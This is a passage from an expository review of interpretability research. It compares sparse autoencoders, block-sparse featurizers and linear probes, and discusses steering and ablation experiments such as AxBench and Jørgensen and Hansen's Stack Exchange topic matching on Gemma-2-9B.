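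On artificial data that combined straight lines with circles, spheres and other curved shapes, all three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for an SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test with 128 features. They recovered less of the variance with both methods, but the block-sparse featurizer had about the same lead over an SAE. They also tried grouping an SAE's atoms after training, using two methods. The average shares of variance recovered were:

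| Method | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by the first method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by the second method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Still, some shapes were split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Which shapes were split varied with the random seed. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete for the same samples, which raised the share of well-recovered curved shapes from 77% to 90%.

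The opposite error also occurs. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw single blocks take on up to three unrelated straight-line features. Fel and colleagues also found that the average concept in DINOv3 has two to four dimensions. They based this on how many dimensions the blocks effectively use, which stayed near three even when each block had 16 available. If some blocks contain several unrelated features, the number of dimensions a block uses overstates the number in a concept.

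The best evidence that a block can match real structure comes from InceptionV1, an older image network. Researchers knew that some of its neurons detect curves at particular angles, and SAEs had found more such detectors. Fel and colleagues found one block that responds to curves at every angle, and the position within the block gives the angle. Its activity also contains a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the known neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

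These results are all about images, though *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the method to models that control robots. Concepts in text may have different shapes. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that visual concepts have so few dimensions because images are views of three-dimensional scenes, and they doubt that blocks will suit every kind of model.

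### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a better dictionary might not contain the features the model uses. Some researchers argue that this problem affects every method that decomposes the activations of one layer in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the activations compactly, from features of the model, which make its computations simple to describe.

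The features an SAE finds can differ from the features a model uses because of the data. Suppose a network processes two numbers separately, but the second happens to be the square of the first in every example. The activations would then lie on a curve. An SAE would divide the curve into short segments and give each its own atom, even though the network doesn't use the relationship between the numbers. Heap and colleagues' random transformers are a real example, since SAEs trained on them find structure that comes from the text.

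The network's own calculations can also leave misleading structure behind. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer combines them to get the square of x:

| x | Neurons | Dot product with (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

A dictionary with one atom for each nonzero row reconstructs each of those rows exactly with a single active atom. But the next layer uses only the component along (1, 2, 2), and the closest of the three atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with that direction. In this example, you could find the direction from the next layer's weights. This would be much harder in a large network, where thousands of such calculations may share the same neurons.

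The earlier examples of red triangles and of animals with attributes raise the same difficulty, since the shortest code might not use the directions that the circuits read. The researchers who make this argument concede that SAEs don't always merge features. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, separate atoms need six active weights, while atoms for the combinations need nine. But they point out that the model could still use the combinations, so the shorter code can also be wrong by separating features.

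Critics reply that a layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. They also see value in knowing that a model represents "red" and "triangle", even if a dictionary groups the two differently from the model. The answer is that the model's neurons contain all the information too, but listing them explains little. The critics respond that people can at least interpret the dictionary's atoms, but can't interpret most neurons.

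Another reply is that studying only the weights might show that a network separates A from B, but you'd need to run the network on real data to learn what A and B are.

Both sides accept that the argument doesn't rule out SAEs. Its proponents conclude that a method also needs information about how the model uses its activations. One option is a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. They admit that transcoders don't solve every problem, because a layer that only rotates the activations would preserve any irrelevant curve in its output, as in the equation for Wx above. The examples are also invented, so they show what can go wrong without establishing how often it happens.

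### Changing one atom

Experiments that change the activations can show whether a direction matters to the model. In an ablation, researchers set an atom's weight to zero. In steering, they set it to a chosen value α, usually a large one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the standard procedure, which changes the code, decodes it, and adds the original reconstruction error back in. If the atom d had the weight z before, everything else cancels out and the new activation is

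x + (α − z)d.

Steering adds a multiple of one vector, d, so the rest of the code doesn't affect the result, except through z. A successful experiment shows that moving along d changes the output as expected. It doesn't show that the sparse code is the right description of the activation, since a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true feature's direction would probably work too.

Ablations have a similar limitation, because they remove everything that lies along the atom. Removing the "short" atom in Chanin and colleagues' example also removes the "starts with S" direction that it absorbed. Jerpelea and Ananthram had the opposite problem with image models, where most concepts involved several blocks. They could confirm that blocks affect their concepts, but only by removing many at once.

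Comparing an atom's effect with that of a random vector can make the atom look more important than it is, because a model may be less sensitive to directions that never occur in practice. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 result in which replacing activations with SAE reconstructions hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such difference when they used the direction between two real activations instead of a random one.

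### Whether atoms are good for steering

*AxBench* (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instructions and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better.

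Jørgensen and Hansen thought poor labels might be the cause, since language models had written the atoms' descriptions. They matched atoms to topics using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts. An atom was a good match for "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. After leaving out rare tags and atoms that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

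Steering Gemma-2-9B with these atoms came close to the *AxBench* result for fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, and about equaled it for several of the websites. Prompting was still better overall, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers looked only at whether the text included the concept. As a check, they tested 100 random atoms with their existing descriptions and got results about as poor as those in *AxBench*.

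The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best strength for each atom, while *AxBench* used one strength for all atoms. Prompting also did better on their topics, which suggests that the topics were easier. And they selected only a few of the roughly 131,000 atoms in each SAE. The experiment shows that some atoms steer well, but not that a typical one does.

They also found that atoms selected only for matching a topic worked almost as well for steering as atoms that had also passed the check for effects on the output. For these atoms, at least, those that were active on a topic could usually also cause the model to write about it. But SAEs with very few active atoms were no better for steering than SAEs with more, though you might expect them to be if shorter codes brought the atoms closer to the model's features.

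Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it over prompting for practical use. They see it mainly as a way for researchers to check what an atom does.

### Atoms and simple probes

A probe is a classifier trained on activations with labeled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of probes trained without labels, because each encoder row is multiplied with the activation in a dot product, as in a linear probe.

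In the tests described earlier, probes trained directly on the activations did better than SAEs, both on Gemma-2-2B and on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. The codes keep most of the information but don't make it easier to detect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that researchers spent much of the late 2010s using probes to find out which facts about grammar and meaning a network's activations contain. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. An SAE atom that detects a concept also shows only that the information is present, until someone changes the activation and sees the expected effect.

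SAEs also take a lot of computation to train. Training the Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, while a linear probe takes very little. The main reason to train an SAE anyway is that you don't have to know in advance what to look for. For example, nobody would have trained a probe to detect repeated passages, but Yun and colleagues found an atom for them. Jørgensen and Hansen's method loses part of this advantage because it can only label atoms for topics that people have already tagged.
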